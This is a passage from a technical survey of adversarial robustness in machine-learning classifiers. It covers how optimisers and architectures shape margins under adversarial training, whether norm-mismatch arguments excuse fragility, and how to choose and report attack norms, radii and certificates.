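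Feng and Paudice construct a worst case of this. For any number of steps T above 64/c, it is a single training point with one coordinate equal to 2 and 16T⁴ tiny ones. Whatever the step size, the adversarial loss after T steps is above a constant that depends only on c. If training continues indefinitely, the loss rises infinitely often, whereas in ordinary logistic regression on separable data it eventually falls at every step. The result is consistent with convergence on a fixed dataset, because the dataset here changes with T. It rules out a uniform guarantee but doesn't describe a typical run, since a thousand steps would require a point with 16 trillion coordinates.

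### When the optimiser's norm fits the attack

Gradient descent contributes the ℓ2 part of the mixed norm, so another optimiser should contribute a different norm. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues prove this in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* for steepest descent with very small steps. If the optimiser measures its steps in ℓr, adversarial training approaches the solution of

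minimise ‖w‖_r + λ‖w‖_* subject to yᵢ w·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every i,

where λ grows with the attack radius. Coordinate descent measures its steps in ℓ1, which is also the dual of ℓ∞. Under ℓ∞ attacks both terms are then the ℓ1 norm, and the limit has the largest possible ℓ∞ margin at every radius below γ∞.

Changing the architecture can have the same effect without changing the optimiser. A diagonal linear network computes (u₊² − u₋²)·x, where u₊ and u₋ are parameter vectors and the squares apply to each coordinate. It can represent every linear classifier. The parameters that produce a weight wᵢ have a total squared size of at least |wᵢ|, so the smallest squared ℓ2 norm of parameters that represent w is ‖w‖₁. Gradient descent favours a small ℓ2 norm in the parameters and therefore a small ℓ1 norm in the weights. Tsilivis and colleagues prove convergence only to a KKT point of the optimisation problem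 over the parameters, though they expect it to be the global minimum.

### Zero robust training error, different test error

Many linear classifiers can withstand every attack on the training points and still differ on new inputs. Tsilivis and colleagues bound the robust error on new inputs when some true weight vector w* labels every input correctly, even after an ℓ∞ change of up to ε. They compare two ways of maximising the margin on the attacked training data, one limiting ‖w‖₁ and the other limiting ‖w‖₂. With m training points, the main terms of the two bounds are:

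- ℓ1: ‖w*‖₁ (X∞ √(2 log 2d) + ε) / (2√m)
- ℓ2: ‖w*‖₂ (X₂ + ε√d) / (2√m)

X∞ and X₂ are the largest ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms of any training input. The factor √d in the second bound comes from the mismatch between ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The first bound has no such factor, but ‖w*‖₁ can be much larger than ‖w*‖₂.

Which bound is smaller therefore depends on how many non-zero entries the true weights and the inputs have. Suppose that d = 1,000, every non-zero entry has size 1, a dense vector has no zeros and a sparse vector has ten non-zero entries. Before division by 2√m, the bounds are:

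| True weights | Inputs | ℓ1 bound | ℓ2 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 3,899 + 1,000ε | 1,000 + 1,000ε |
| Sparse | Dense | 39 + 10ε | 100 + 100ε |
| Dense | Sparse | 3,899 + 1,000ε | 100 + 1,000ε |
| Sparse | Sparse | 39 + 10ε | 10 + 100ε |

When the weights are sparse and the inputs dense, ℓ1 is better with or without an attack, and the attack widens the gap. When both are sparse, ℓ2 is better without an attack, but ℓ1 overtakes it at an attack radius of about 0.32.

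Dense weights with sparse inputs are the counterexample to the rule of always penalising the dual of the attack norm. The true classifier's output is at most 10 on any input, while ‖w*‖₁ is 1,000, so even this classifier withstands ℓ∞ changes of at most 0.01. At these radii the ℓ2 bound is at most 110 and the ℓ1 bound is about 3,900. Penalising the ℓ1 norm gives the largest ℓ∞ margin on the training points, but it favours a sparse classifier when the true one is dense.

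These upper bounds are loose. With dense weights and dense inputs, even the smaller one is uninformative below about 250,000 training points. The simulations are a better guide to the size of the effect. Tsilivis and colleagues first ran coordinate descent without attacks to measure each dataset's largest ℓ∞ margin, ε*. They then trained with ℓ∞ attacks smaller than ε*, so some linear classifier could always classify every training point correctly under attack.

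When the true weights and the inputs each had 512 non-zero entries, gradient descent and coordinate descent generalised about equally well in ordinary training. In adversarial training on small training sets, the gap between robust training accuracy and robust test accuracy was more than 20 percentage points smaller for coordinate descent. The bound had predicted similar results or a small advantage for ℓ2. With only four non-zero true weights, coordinate descent already did better in ordinary training, and attacks at a quarter of ε* increased its lead. Gradient descent also generalised better on a diagonal network than on an ordinary linear model in both settings.

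Coordinate descent had no advantage over gradient descent when the true weights were dense and the inputs very sparse, as the bounds suggest. Its advantage was largest at moderate radii, because the choice of algorithm stops mattering as the radius approaches ε*.

### From linear models to images

Tsilivis and colleagues then trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on MNIST images of the digits 2 and 7, using gradient descent and sign gradient descent. Without attacks, the two optimisers reached similar test accuracy. With ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.2, both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but sign gradient descent's robust test accuracy was on average 4.11 percentage points higher over three random seeds. Sign gradient descent also avoided robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy falls late in training while robust training accuracy keeps rising.

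In convolutional networks with bias terms, trained on all ten digits, gradient descent did better than sign gradient descent, and the difference grew as the training set shrank and the attack radius increased. The linear theory predicts the opposite, because it pairs sign gradient descent with ℓ1 attacks, but that pairing does not carry over to networks. The experiments support the claim that the optimiser matters more under attack, but they give no rule for choosing one.

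### Muon

A larger comparison included Muon, which adjusts each update so that all its singular values are close to 1. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained five architectures on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), Muon and AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights separately from the gradient step. They used ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255, ℓ2 attacks of 0.5 and ℓ1 attacks of 12, each alone, and a mixture of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. The table gives robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks after ℓ∞ training, using the best saved version of each network. The first three rows are convolutional networks, and the last two are vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

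| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 45.8% | 39.6% | 43.9% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 44.1% | 42.5% | 46.7% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 41.1% | 42.6% | 46.6% |
| ViT-B | 31.0% | 12.1% | 30.4% |
| ViT-L | 34.3% | 12.9% | 31.8% |

Muon beat AdamW on every network and beat SGD on the two wide ones. It was also vulnerable to robust overfitting, and on ViT-B its ℓ∞ robust accuracy had dropped to 19.9% by the last epoch. As usual, training on one attack norm gave much less protection against others, whichever optimiser was used.

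Yan and colleagues also compared Muon with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which computes each gradient after moving the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss. On WideResNet-34-10 under ℓ∞ attacks, the best SAM network reached 46.1%, almost the same as Muon. At the end of training, SAM had 46.2%, while Muon had fallen to 43.8%. They also trained a 50-layer network on ImageNet with a mixture of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks and tested it on 2,000 images. Against ℓ∞ attacks, SGD reached 22.2%, Muon 19.0% and AdamW 7.6%.

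Several features of the study make small differences hard to interpret. The CIFAR-10 tables do not report variation between random seeds. The paper gives shared starting learning rates for each family of architectures, with a separate setting to stabilise AdamW on transformers, so unequal tuning could explain some of the differences. For WideResNet-34-10, the figures the paper attributes to AutoAttack, a strong standard collection of attacks, match its main results to two decimal places. The main results are supposed to come from a single weaker attack, so it is unclear which attack produced these figures. The three optimisers did rank in the same order on that network under two other attacks, each with 100 steps.

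The theory supports a narrower claim than the experiments. Each Muon step changes the spectral norm of a weight matrix by at most about the learning rate η, and weight decay multiplies the matrix by 1 − ηλ, so the spectral norm can never exceed the larger of its starting value and about 1/λ. With the study's λ of 0.0005, this bound is about 2,000 per layer. The product of the bounds over all layers limits how much the network can amplify an ℓ2 change, and multiplying by √d, where d is the input dimension, gives the limit for ℓ∞ changes. For a plain 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, the guarantee at 8/255 would need an output margin of about 6 × 10⁵⁹. Yan and colleagues describe the theorem as a statement about stability, not a usable certificate.

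The measured spectral norms ranged from about 1 to 55, far below the ceiling, and SGD often had the smallest. On PreActResNet-18, AdamW had the smallest norms and the lowest ℓ∞ robust accuracy, so the size of the norm cannot explain the ranking. Yan and colleagues suggest that the balance between singular values matters more. On that network, the average ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value in a layer stayed near 5 for Muon and was similar for SGD, but it rose to about 50 for AdamW. This is a correlation across three optimisers on one architecture. The theory covers ℓ∞ attacks only by converting them to ℓ2 at the worst-case rate, so it cannot predict which optimiser's norm suits which attack.

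## Whether the fragility is real

Optimisers, learned feature maps and adversarial training can all give a classifier a large margin in a norm other than the attacker's. Someone who wants to defend such a classifier after a successful attack can argue as follows:

1. The classifier maximises its smallest distance to the boundary in the margin norm.
2. The attacker's change is small in a different norm, the attack norm.
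3. A change that is small in the attack norm can be large in the margin norm.
4. Therefore the attack reveals a change of units and no defect in the classifier.

### How far the premises go

Outside support vector machines and idealised linear training, the claim that a classifier maximises its margin is often false and at best approximate. For most deep networks, nobody can name an input norm in which training maximises the margin. Without such a norm, one cannot attribute the classifier's fragility to norm mismatch.

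For most pairs of norms in high dimensions, a change can be small in one norm and large in the other, but blaming the norm mismatch for the fragility requires this to be true of the attack in question. The margin guarantees that a successful attack on a training point is large in the margin norm, but it doesn't guarantee this for test points. A successful attack on a test point may be small in both norms, in which case the mismatch doesn't explain it. Anyone defending the classifier on these grounds should therefore measure the attack in the margin norm.

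Even if all the premises hold, they show only that the attack is consistent with the margin guarantee. To conclude that the classifier has no defect, one must also assume that it may legitimately change its answer after any input perturbation that is large in the margin norm. The objections all concern this unstated assumption.

### What the attacker can do

The margin norm depends on the optimiser, and an attacker doesn't have to keep changes small in that norm. If a change is easy for the attacker to make and flips the decision, its length in the margin norm doesn't matter to people who rely on the classifier.

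The best argument against treating the fragility as real is that the attack norm may be no better a measure of robustness than the ℓ2 norm. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 is a research convention, and it may not describe the constraints on real attackers. Suppose that each coordinate in the earlier example, with one strong coordinate and a hundred weak ones, is the reading of a separate sensor. An attacker who can tamper with only one sensor cannot carry out the ℓ∞ attack, which shifts all 101 readings. This attacker must shift the strong reading by 2 to reach the boundary of the ℓ2-optimal classifier, but only by 1 to reach the boundary of the classifier that uses only the strong sensor. The ℓ2-optimal classifier is therefore twice as robust against this attacker, although it looked 5.5 times as fragile under ℓ∞ attacks.

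The defence succeeds here only because the attacker does not have access to every sensor. It fails for an image classifier that accepts uploaded files, since the sender controls every pixel.

### A metric built from the classifier

The defence also becomes empty if the measure of distance can be chosen to suit the classifier. For any linear classifier with weights w, let the length of a change δ be |w·δ|. This is a seminorm in which changes that leave the classifier's output the same have length zero. If another classifier's weights point in a different direction, an attacker can cross its boundary with a change of length zero, so its margin is zero. The classifier with weights w therefore has the largest margin in this seminorm, provided that it separates the training data and its boundary lies midway between the nearest points of the two classes. Every separating direction, including the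 most fragile, thus has the largest margin in some seminorm. The same construction works for a network f if the distance between x and x′ is |f(x) − f(x′)|.

Real methods can come close to this. For a linear f, the update of a recursive feature machine produces exactly this seminorm. Robustness measured in a metric computed from a classifier's own gradients is therefore weak evidence that the classifier is not fragile.

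The obvious solution is to choose the margin norm without using the classifier's outputs. The Mahalanobis norm meets this condition when it is computed from the noise within each class. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) also avoids using them by fitting a generative model to examples of perturbed data, and the resulting set of allowed changes can be used to train or test any classifier. For malicious PDF files, the label itself can be checked independently. Wang and colleagues note in their work on classifiers and oracles that running the altered file in a virtual machine shows whether it is still malicious.

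Choosing the metric independently of the classifier makes the defence meaningful, but it does not guarantee that the metric is correct. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call a distance aligned with the true labels if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. They prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task. Given such a distance and one labelled example of each class, a nearest-neighbour rule makes no mistakes. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance if the distance is set to 0 between inputs it puts in the same class and 1 between all others. A metric built from a classifier's own decisions is therefore aligned only if those decisions already divide the inputs correctly, which is what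 the defence was meant to establish.

### Whether the true label changes

We can judge a single attack without a complete metric by checking whether the altered input still belongs to its original class. If it does, the classifier is wrong, however large the change is in the margin norm. Otherwise, the classifier may have been right to change its answer, and the attack norm or its radius was badly chosen.

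Tramèr and colleagues showed that the second case occurs. They altered MNIST digits within an ℓ∞ budget to change the digit people saw, and asked 40 people to label the results. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit.

| ℓ∞ budget | Automated alterations that changed the label | Alterations by hand that changed the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
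| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They then tested a network proven to be at least 87% accurate under all ℓ∞ changes of size 0.4. It agreed with the human labels on 63% of the automated alterations and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but it measures accuracy against the original label, even when the change has turned the digit into a different one. On the alterations of size 0.3 that did change the label, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained in ℓ∞ never did. Some of the ordinary network's sensitivity to ℓ∞ changes was therefore appropriate.

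The excuse that an attack changed the true class depends on large radii. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255, about three times the usual radius, reliably misled human labellers. Attacks on ordinary networks also tend to leave the true class intact. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) analyses a model in which one feature strongly indicates the true class and many irrelevant features correlate with it weakly. In that model, attacks on an ordinary classifier use the irrelevant features, while attacks on a robust classifier use the strong feature. So the excuse applies mostly to classifiers that are already robust.

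Norm mismatch is a valid defence of the classifier if the attack's change to the input alters the true label, or if no attacker can make that change. Otherwise, it explains why the classifier fails, but the fragility is real.

### When the defender does not know the metric

A designer might still object that nobody specified the attack norm before training. Döttling, Grosse and colleagues (2020) prove in *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* that not knowing the norm can make robustness unattainable for any classifier of limited size.

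In this problem, each input has n parts, and every part encrypts the same bit, which is the input's class. Each part has its own secret key, and the keys are so long that storing one takes up much of the model. The metric determines how much of the attacker's budget each change uses. Changing a protected part uses the whole budget, while changing an unprotected one uses only 1/n of it.

Suppose the input has three parts, and the metric leaves one of them unprotected. A designer who knows the metric stores the key to a protected part, and the attacker can never mislead the classifier. A designer who doesn't know the metric, and has room for only one key, must choose one part to rely on. The attacker can find out which part by replacing one part at a time with an encryption of the opposite bit and checking whether the classifier's answers change. The attacker then picks a metric that leaves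 that part unprotected. A model with room for all three keys avoids this problem, because it can decrypt every part and take a majority vote.

The general result has the same structure. With n = 10,000 and keys of 10¹⁰ bits, a model of about 10¹⁰ bits is enough if the designer knows the metric. If the attacker chooses the metric afterwards, Döttling and colleagues give 2.5 × 10¹² bits as a size below which every efficient classifier fails. The general formula in their theorem, nℓ/2 for keys of ℓ bits, gives a higher threshold of 5 × 10¹³ bits.

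The fragility here is real because the attack leaves the true label unchanged: most parts of the input still encode the original class. It is not the result of a mistake, since a small classifier has to commit to something. But the problem is artificial, and the attacker is unusually powerful because it can query the classifier before choosing a metric. The theorem shows that such problems exist, but not that classifying photographs is one of them. A designer who lacks a description of the allowed changes may still have some other access to them, and *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) studies which guarantees are possible in that case.

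### Fragility without a mismatch

A classifier can also be fragile in the norm in which its training favours a large margin. Norm mismatch does not explain this fragility, even if the attacker also uses another norm. In one such case, gradient descent produces fragile two-layer networks even though robust ones exist, and there are at least three other cases.

A single hard training point can determine the margin. Suppose each class has 99 typical points at y·(3, 0) and one hard point at y·(0.1, 1), where y = ±1 is the class label. With weights (1, 0), the typical points are at ℓ2 distance 3 from the boundary and the hard ones at 0.1. The ℓ2 maximum-margin classifier through the origin has weights proportional to (1, 2.9), which puts every point at distance 0.98. This raises the smallest distance almost tenfold but lowers the average from 2.97 to 0.98.

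Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, used gradient descent to fit a logistic regression that separates MNIST zeros from ones. During training, the smallest ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary rose towards that of a support vector machine, while the average distance fell on both training and test images. Both trends continued after the training error reached zero. They found the same pattern in deeper networks on CIFAR-10, using approximate distances.

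Another method combined a reward for a large average margin with a penalty that limits how much each layer can stretch its input. In a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, it raised accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of size 0.4 from 10.0% to 35.7%, while accuracy without attacks fell from 54.0% to 50.4%. Most of the gain came from the penalty, which alone raised accuracy under attack to 32.6%.

Gradient descent treats the constant b as one more weight and keeps it small like the others. Nar, Ocal and colleagues show in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples* (2019) that this can greatly reduce the margin when the data lie in a low-dimensional slice of the input space, away from the origin. For example, with one point from each class, at (21, 1) and (19, 1), the maximum-margin boundary is the line x₁ = 20, at distance 1 from both points. This boundary needs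 b = −20 when w = (1, 0). Gradient descent can instead reach w = (1, −10) and b = −10, which give the same outputs at both points and have a smaller sum of squares, but the resulting boundary is only 1/√101 ≈ 0.1 from the points.

In general, let γ be the best ℓ2 margin, B the learned constant, and Δ_k the fixed value that all the data share along the k-th constant direction. The margin is then at most

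1 / √(1/γ² + B²ΣΔ_k²).

Nar and colleagues argue that more constant directions make a poor margin more likely, but B also changes with the number of constant directions. If the example has a hundred constant coordinates equal to 1 instead of a single one, the margin improves to 0.45, because many small weights can together produce the offset.

One proposed remedy, differential training, applies the loss to differences between points of opposite classes, which removes any common offset. For linear classifiers, it provably recovers the maximum-margin direction. On networks, the same loss gave a large margin in the last layer's features but not in the input space, which is a learned-seminorm mismatch. A squared-error version did better. On CIFAR-10 planes and horses, it was much more accurate under two standard attacks than ordinary training, but this result covers only one pair of classes.

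A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by storing them as directions that are not at right angles, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others, and an attacker can add up many of these small effects. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks became more vulnerable as the number of features per dimension rose.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a task in which they could recompute the true class after any change to the input. Each input coordinate is evidence for one class, and the class with the largest total is correct. When the network had as many hidden dimensions as classes, they found no change in 1,000 attempts that altered the network's answer but not the true class. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded,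 and accuracy under attack fell as the number of classes per dimension rose.

They also derive the best ℓ2 attack from the network's weights and find that gradient-based attacks closely match it, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This is weaker evidence, because the derived direction, Aᵀu, is the best ℓ2 attack on any linear classifier on features Ax, with or without superposition.

In image classifiers, the effect depends on how much the features are compressed. When Stevinson and colleagues squeezed the last layer of a CIFAR-10 vision transformer to two dimensions, the overlap between the ten class directions predicted how an attack would affect the scores of the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. In a transformer with the full 384 dimensions, it was 0.14 under light weight decay and 0.79 under heavier weight decay, which compresses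 the features. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for fragility but not necessary.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, consider a stronger claim, that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In their toy networks, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In 18-layer networks trained on ImageNet, they could measure superposition only indirectly, by how well a sparse autoencoder (a tool that breaks activity into separate features) reconstructed the network's activity. The reconstructions were better for more robust networks. But they had no way to remove superposition from a real network and see whether it became robust.

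### Three distances

Three measurements distinguish most of these cases: the smallest distance from a training point to the classifier's boundary in the margin norm, the smallest distance in the attack norm, and the largest value of that second distance that any classifier could achieve. A misclassified point should count as distance zero. Otherwise, a useless classifier that gives every input the same class would count as robust, a problem Wang and colleagues note with their own definition.

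Lengths in different norms are not comparable, so the margin-norm distance can be interpreted only relative to its own maximum, which the table gives in brackets. In the second row, the two points are y·(0.1, …, 0.1), each with a hundred coordinates.

| Data | Margin norm | Attack norm | Best in the attack norm | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strong and 100 weak coordinates | ℓ2: 1.414 (1.414) | ℓ∞: 0.182 | 1 | Norm mismatch |
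| 100 equal coordinates | ℓ2: 1 (1) | ℓ∞: 0.1 | 0.1 | Classes close in the attack norm |
| Offset points (21, 1) and (19, 1) | ℓ2: 0.1 (1) | ℓ2: 0.1 | 1 | Training missed the margin |
| 99 typical points and one hard point per class | ℓ2: 0.98 (0.98) | ℓ2: 0.98 | 0.98 | Smallest distance hides the average |

In the first row, retraining for the attack norm can close the gap. In the second, the norms differ but the mismatch does not reduce robustness, and only better measurements of the inputs would help. For the offset points, the training needs a repair, such as centring the data, and changing the norm would not fix the problem. The last row looks perfect on all three measurements, so the distances of the other points need checking too, preferably on test data.

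For a real network, attack searches give only an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary in the attack norm, but the best distance any classifier can achieve on a given dataset is easier to find. The pairing argument of Bhagoji and colleagues limits it to half the distance between the closest two examples of different classes, and a classifier that gives each input the class of its nearest example reaches this limit.

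*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports these separations in ℓ∞. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest two images of different classes are 0.212 apart, so the best achievable distance is 0.106, more than three times the usual attack radius of 8/255. On SVHN, the best achievable distance is 0.047, about one and a half times the radius, after three duplicate or very noisy examples are removed. So neither the full training sets nor the smaller samples that Bhagoji and colleagues tested make fragility unavoidable at this radius.

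Half the separation between classes can still overstate how robust a classifier should be. On MNIST it is 0.37, yet Tramèr and colleagues changed the true label of about a fifth of their digits with perturbations of at most 0.3. It is also a poor predictor of the robustness that training achieves. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) reports that classifiers trained on different variants of MNIST reached different robust accuracies, even though the distances between classes were equal.

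Any of these problems could therefore explain why a network falls short of the bound. To test for a mismatch, researchers can retrain the network with a method that favours the attack norm, using the same data and architecture. If the distance in the attack norm rises while the distance in the old margin norm falls, the choice of norm accounts for the part of the shortfall that retraining removed.

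## Choosing and reporting the attack norm

Retraining for the attack norm is worth the effort only if that norm describes an attack that someone could carry out. The changes an attacker can make in the application mostly determine the norm. They also limit the radius, as does the requirement that the changes leave the true label intact.

### From attacker to norm and radius

The ℓ∞ norm fits an attacker who can shift every measurement by up to the same tolerance. The ℓ1 norm fits a limit on the total absolute change, however the attacker spreads it across coordinates. The ℓ2 norm fits a limit on the energy of an added signal, since energy grows with the square of the change. ℓ0, the number of coordinates that change, fits an attacker who can overwrite a few coordinates completely. It is not a norm, because doubling a change leaves the count the same, but many attacks use it.

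Real limits often combine these. Return to the 101 sensors, one strong and a hundred weak, and suppose an attacker can tamper with any k of them and shift each reading by up to ε. Against a linear classifier, the best attack picks the k largest absolute weights and shifts the output by ε times their sum. That sum is the dual norm of max(‖δ‖∞, ‖δ‖₁/k), so the distance formula still applies. The ℓ2-optimal classifier fails at

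ε = 2 / (1 + 0.1(k − 1)),

and the classifier that uses only the strong sensor fails at ε = 1 for every k. The two are equally robust at k = 11. Below that the ℓ2-optimal classifier is better, and above it the other one is. Which classifier to install therefore depends on how many sensors an attacker can reach, and no convention about norms can answer that.

Researchers have often chosen the radius with less care. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) describes earlier choices as arbitrary for each dataset and proposes a rule based on the adversarial success rate,

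η(ε) = 1 − (accuracy under attack at ε) / (accuracy without attack).

The user fixes a target for η and looks for the ε that produces it. A model with 90% accuracy that falls to 45% under attack has η = 0.5. The rule gives experiments on different datasets a similar difficulty, but it doesn't suit a security claim. If the user chooses a separate radius for each model, a more robust model gets a larger one, and all models end up with the same success rate. The radius has to be based on what the attacker can do and which perturbations preserve the true label, and be the same for every model in a comparison.

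### When the label changes but the answer does not

An attack radius can be so large that a perturbation within it changes the true class. Suppose the true class is the sign of the first coordinate, and a training point has the value 0.1 there. Training against changes of up to 0.3 pushes the model to give the same answer at −0.2, which belongs to the other class. If training succeeds, the model is wrong there, but the error is counted as a success in the usual calculation of robust accuracy.

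Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, calls a perturbed input an invariance-based adversarial example if the perturbation changes the true label but not the model's answer. The paper's attacks found such examples inside the ℓp ball for image classifiers that were then among the most robust, and these classifiers were more vulnerable to them than undefended ones.

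In MNIST experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, people relabelled altered digits. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, handmade alterations changed the label people gave more than twice as often as automated ones did, so a radius that passes an automated check may still be too large. Random noise is an even weaker test. A better test is to let people try to change the label within the radius. Even then, using one radius for all inputs is a compromise, because some inputs lie closer than others to the true border between classes.

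### Units and preprocessing

An ℓp length combines numbers from different coordinates, so it depends on the units of each. Take the earlier classifier with w = (3, −4) and b = −3, at the point (2, −1), where the output is 7. Suppose the second coordinate is a length in centimetres. Writing it in millimetres multiplies the coordinate by 10 and divides its weight by 10. The classifier still makes the same decision about every object, but all the distances change:

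| Unit of the second coordinate | Weights | ℓ1 distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millimetres | (3, −0.4) | 2.33 | 2.31 | 2.06 |
| Centimetres | (3, −4) | 1.75 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| Decimetres | (3, −40) | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.163 |

An ℓ2 attack of radius 1.5 succeeds when the second coordinate is measured in centimetres but fails when it is measured in millimetres. The shortest ℓ2 change that succeeds also changes direction, from (−0.84, +1.12) in centimetres to (−2.29, +0.31) in millimetres, where it falls almost entirely on the first coordinate. Adjusting the radius cannot compensate, because a circle in one set of units is an ellipse in the other.

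Units affect training too. For two opposite points ±(a, b), the ℓ2 maximum-margin weights are proportional to (a, b). Multiplying the second coordinate by s before training makes the weights, written in the old units, proportional to (a, s²b). Changing that coordinate from centimetres to millimetres therefore multiplies its relative weight by 100. The feature map diag(1, 20) is the case s = 20, so choosing units amounts to choosing a seminorm by hand.

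Image pixels share a unit, but the meaning of an attack radius still depends on the overall scale and the preprocessing. A radius of 8/255 on values from 0 to 1 is a radius of 8 on values from 0 to 255. Many pipelines also subtract a mean from each colour channel and divide by the channel's standard deviation. If that deviation is 0.25, an attack that adds 8/255 after this step changes the original pixel values by only 2/255. Scionis and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by keeping all colour values, including the attacked ones, between 0 and 1. No value can then change by more than 1, so an attack must change at least 12 values to use its full ℓ1 budget of 12.

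The Mahalanobis length of a change does not depend on the units of the coordinates, because rescaling a coordinate also changes the covariance matrix. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove the same kind of invariance for the largest ratio of length under the target model to length under the proxy.

### Where no ℓp norm fits

In a 32 × 32 colour image with a black left half and a white right half, moving the edge by one column changes 96 colour values by 1 each. This change has an ℓ1 length of 96, an ℓ2 length of 9.8 and an ℓ∞ length of 1. Changing every colour value by 8/255, the usual ℓ∞ limit, gives almost the same ℓ1 length but a much shorter ℓ2 length (1.74) and ℓ∞ length (0.031). People would still see the same picture after the edge moved, but an ℓ∞ radius large enough to allow the move would allow every possible image.

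Perceptual metrics are meant to measure the differences people notice. LPIPS, which Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares the features of two images in a trained network, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. Because such a metric is learned, it can assign a small distance to a visible change, as any learned seminorm can.

With text, the difficulty starts earlier, because words cannot change by a small amount. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari test FinBERT, a sentiment classifier for financial text, and use another language model, Sentence-BERT, as a proxy for closeness of meaning. Their flip condition gives each text a critical budget, the smallest η at which the linearised classifier's label changes. The share of texts whose critical budget is below η, plotted against η, is the text counterpart of a plot of robust accuracy against radius for images. In practice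 an attacker tries a finite list of paraphrases. One success shows that the classifier is vulnerable, but failure on the whole list is weak evidence of robustness unless the paraphrases cover the neighbourhood of the original text densely enough.

Tables of mixed data, such as loan applications, raise several problems for the choice of norm. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of changing a person's status from "employed" to "unemployed". This change can have an ℓ0 length of 1, the smallest possible, although it greatly alters what the record means. The length also depends on the encoding, and is 2 if each category has its own 0-or-1 column, because the change then alters two columns. Some features are beyond the applicant's control, and others depend on each other. An attack that raises monthly income without raising yearly income produces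 a record that a simple check would reject.

*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) illustrates this on Adult, a dataset of census records, where examples from a one-step gradient attack within an ℓp limit visibly left the distribution of the real records. *TabAttackBench* (2025) therefore scores attacks on four properties besides success rate: proximity (how far the record moved), sparsity (how many features changed), deviation (how unusual the new record is) and sensitivity (whether the attack changed features that normally vary little). Four scores are harder to compare than one radius, but it is usually more useful for a bank to know which fields an applicant can falsify and which combinations the bank would accept.

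### Attacks and certificates

Once the norm and radius ε are chosen, one option is a fixed-radius attack. It searches for a change to the input, no larger than ε in that norm, that makes the model misclassify it, and gives robust accuracy at that radius only. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, works this way. It runs four attacks in sequence, three that use the model's gradients and one that only queries its outputs.

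A minimum-norm attack searches for the shortest successful change of any length. Scionis and colleagues convert one of AutoAttack's methods into this form:

1. Estimate the distance to the boundary by treating the network as linear, which means using the dual norm of the gradient, as in the distance formula.
2. Take gradient steps inside a ball of that radius.
3. After a success, shrink the ball towards the length of the best change so far. After a failure, enlarge it.

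One run of a minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each image. The share of images with distances above ε is the robust accuracy at ε, so that run gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε.

With either kind of attack, a poor search makes the model appear more robust than it is. A certificate proves that no change up to some radius alters the decision, and a weak proof understates robustness by giving a radius that is too small. The true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack.

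Randomised smoothing is the certificate that scales most easily to large networks. It replaces the classifier with a majority vote over its predictions on many copies of the input, each with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If the winning class gets a share p > 1/2 of the votes, no change with ℓ2 norm below σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the winner. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, that radius is 0.64. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original one, and its radius is measured in ℓ2. On a CIFAR-10 image, it guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.64/55.4, or about 3/255.

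The evaluator has to estimate p from samples, so the radius that can be certified also depends on how many are drawn. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, describes testing software that allows 100 or 1,000 samples. Even if all the samples agree, the largest radius that anyone can certify with 99.9% confidence at σ = 0.5 is about 0.75 with 100 samples and 1.23 with 1,000. Verification programs can bound the outputs of small networks directly, though Talluri cites work that found bugs in three established verifiers.

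### Weak attacks and hidden gradients

*S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of a small adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255. With the model and radius fixed, accuracy falls as the attack's search improves, from 58.7% under a one-step attack to 53.8% under a 20-step attack, 51.8% under a 20-step attack with a different loss, and 48.6% under AutoAttack.

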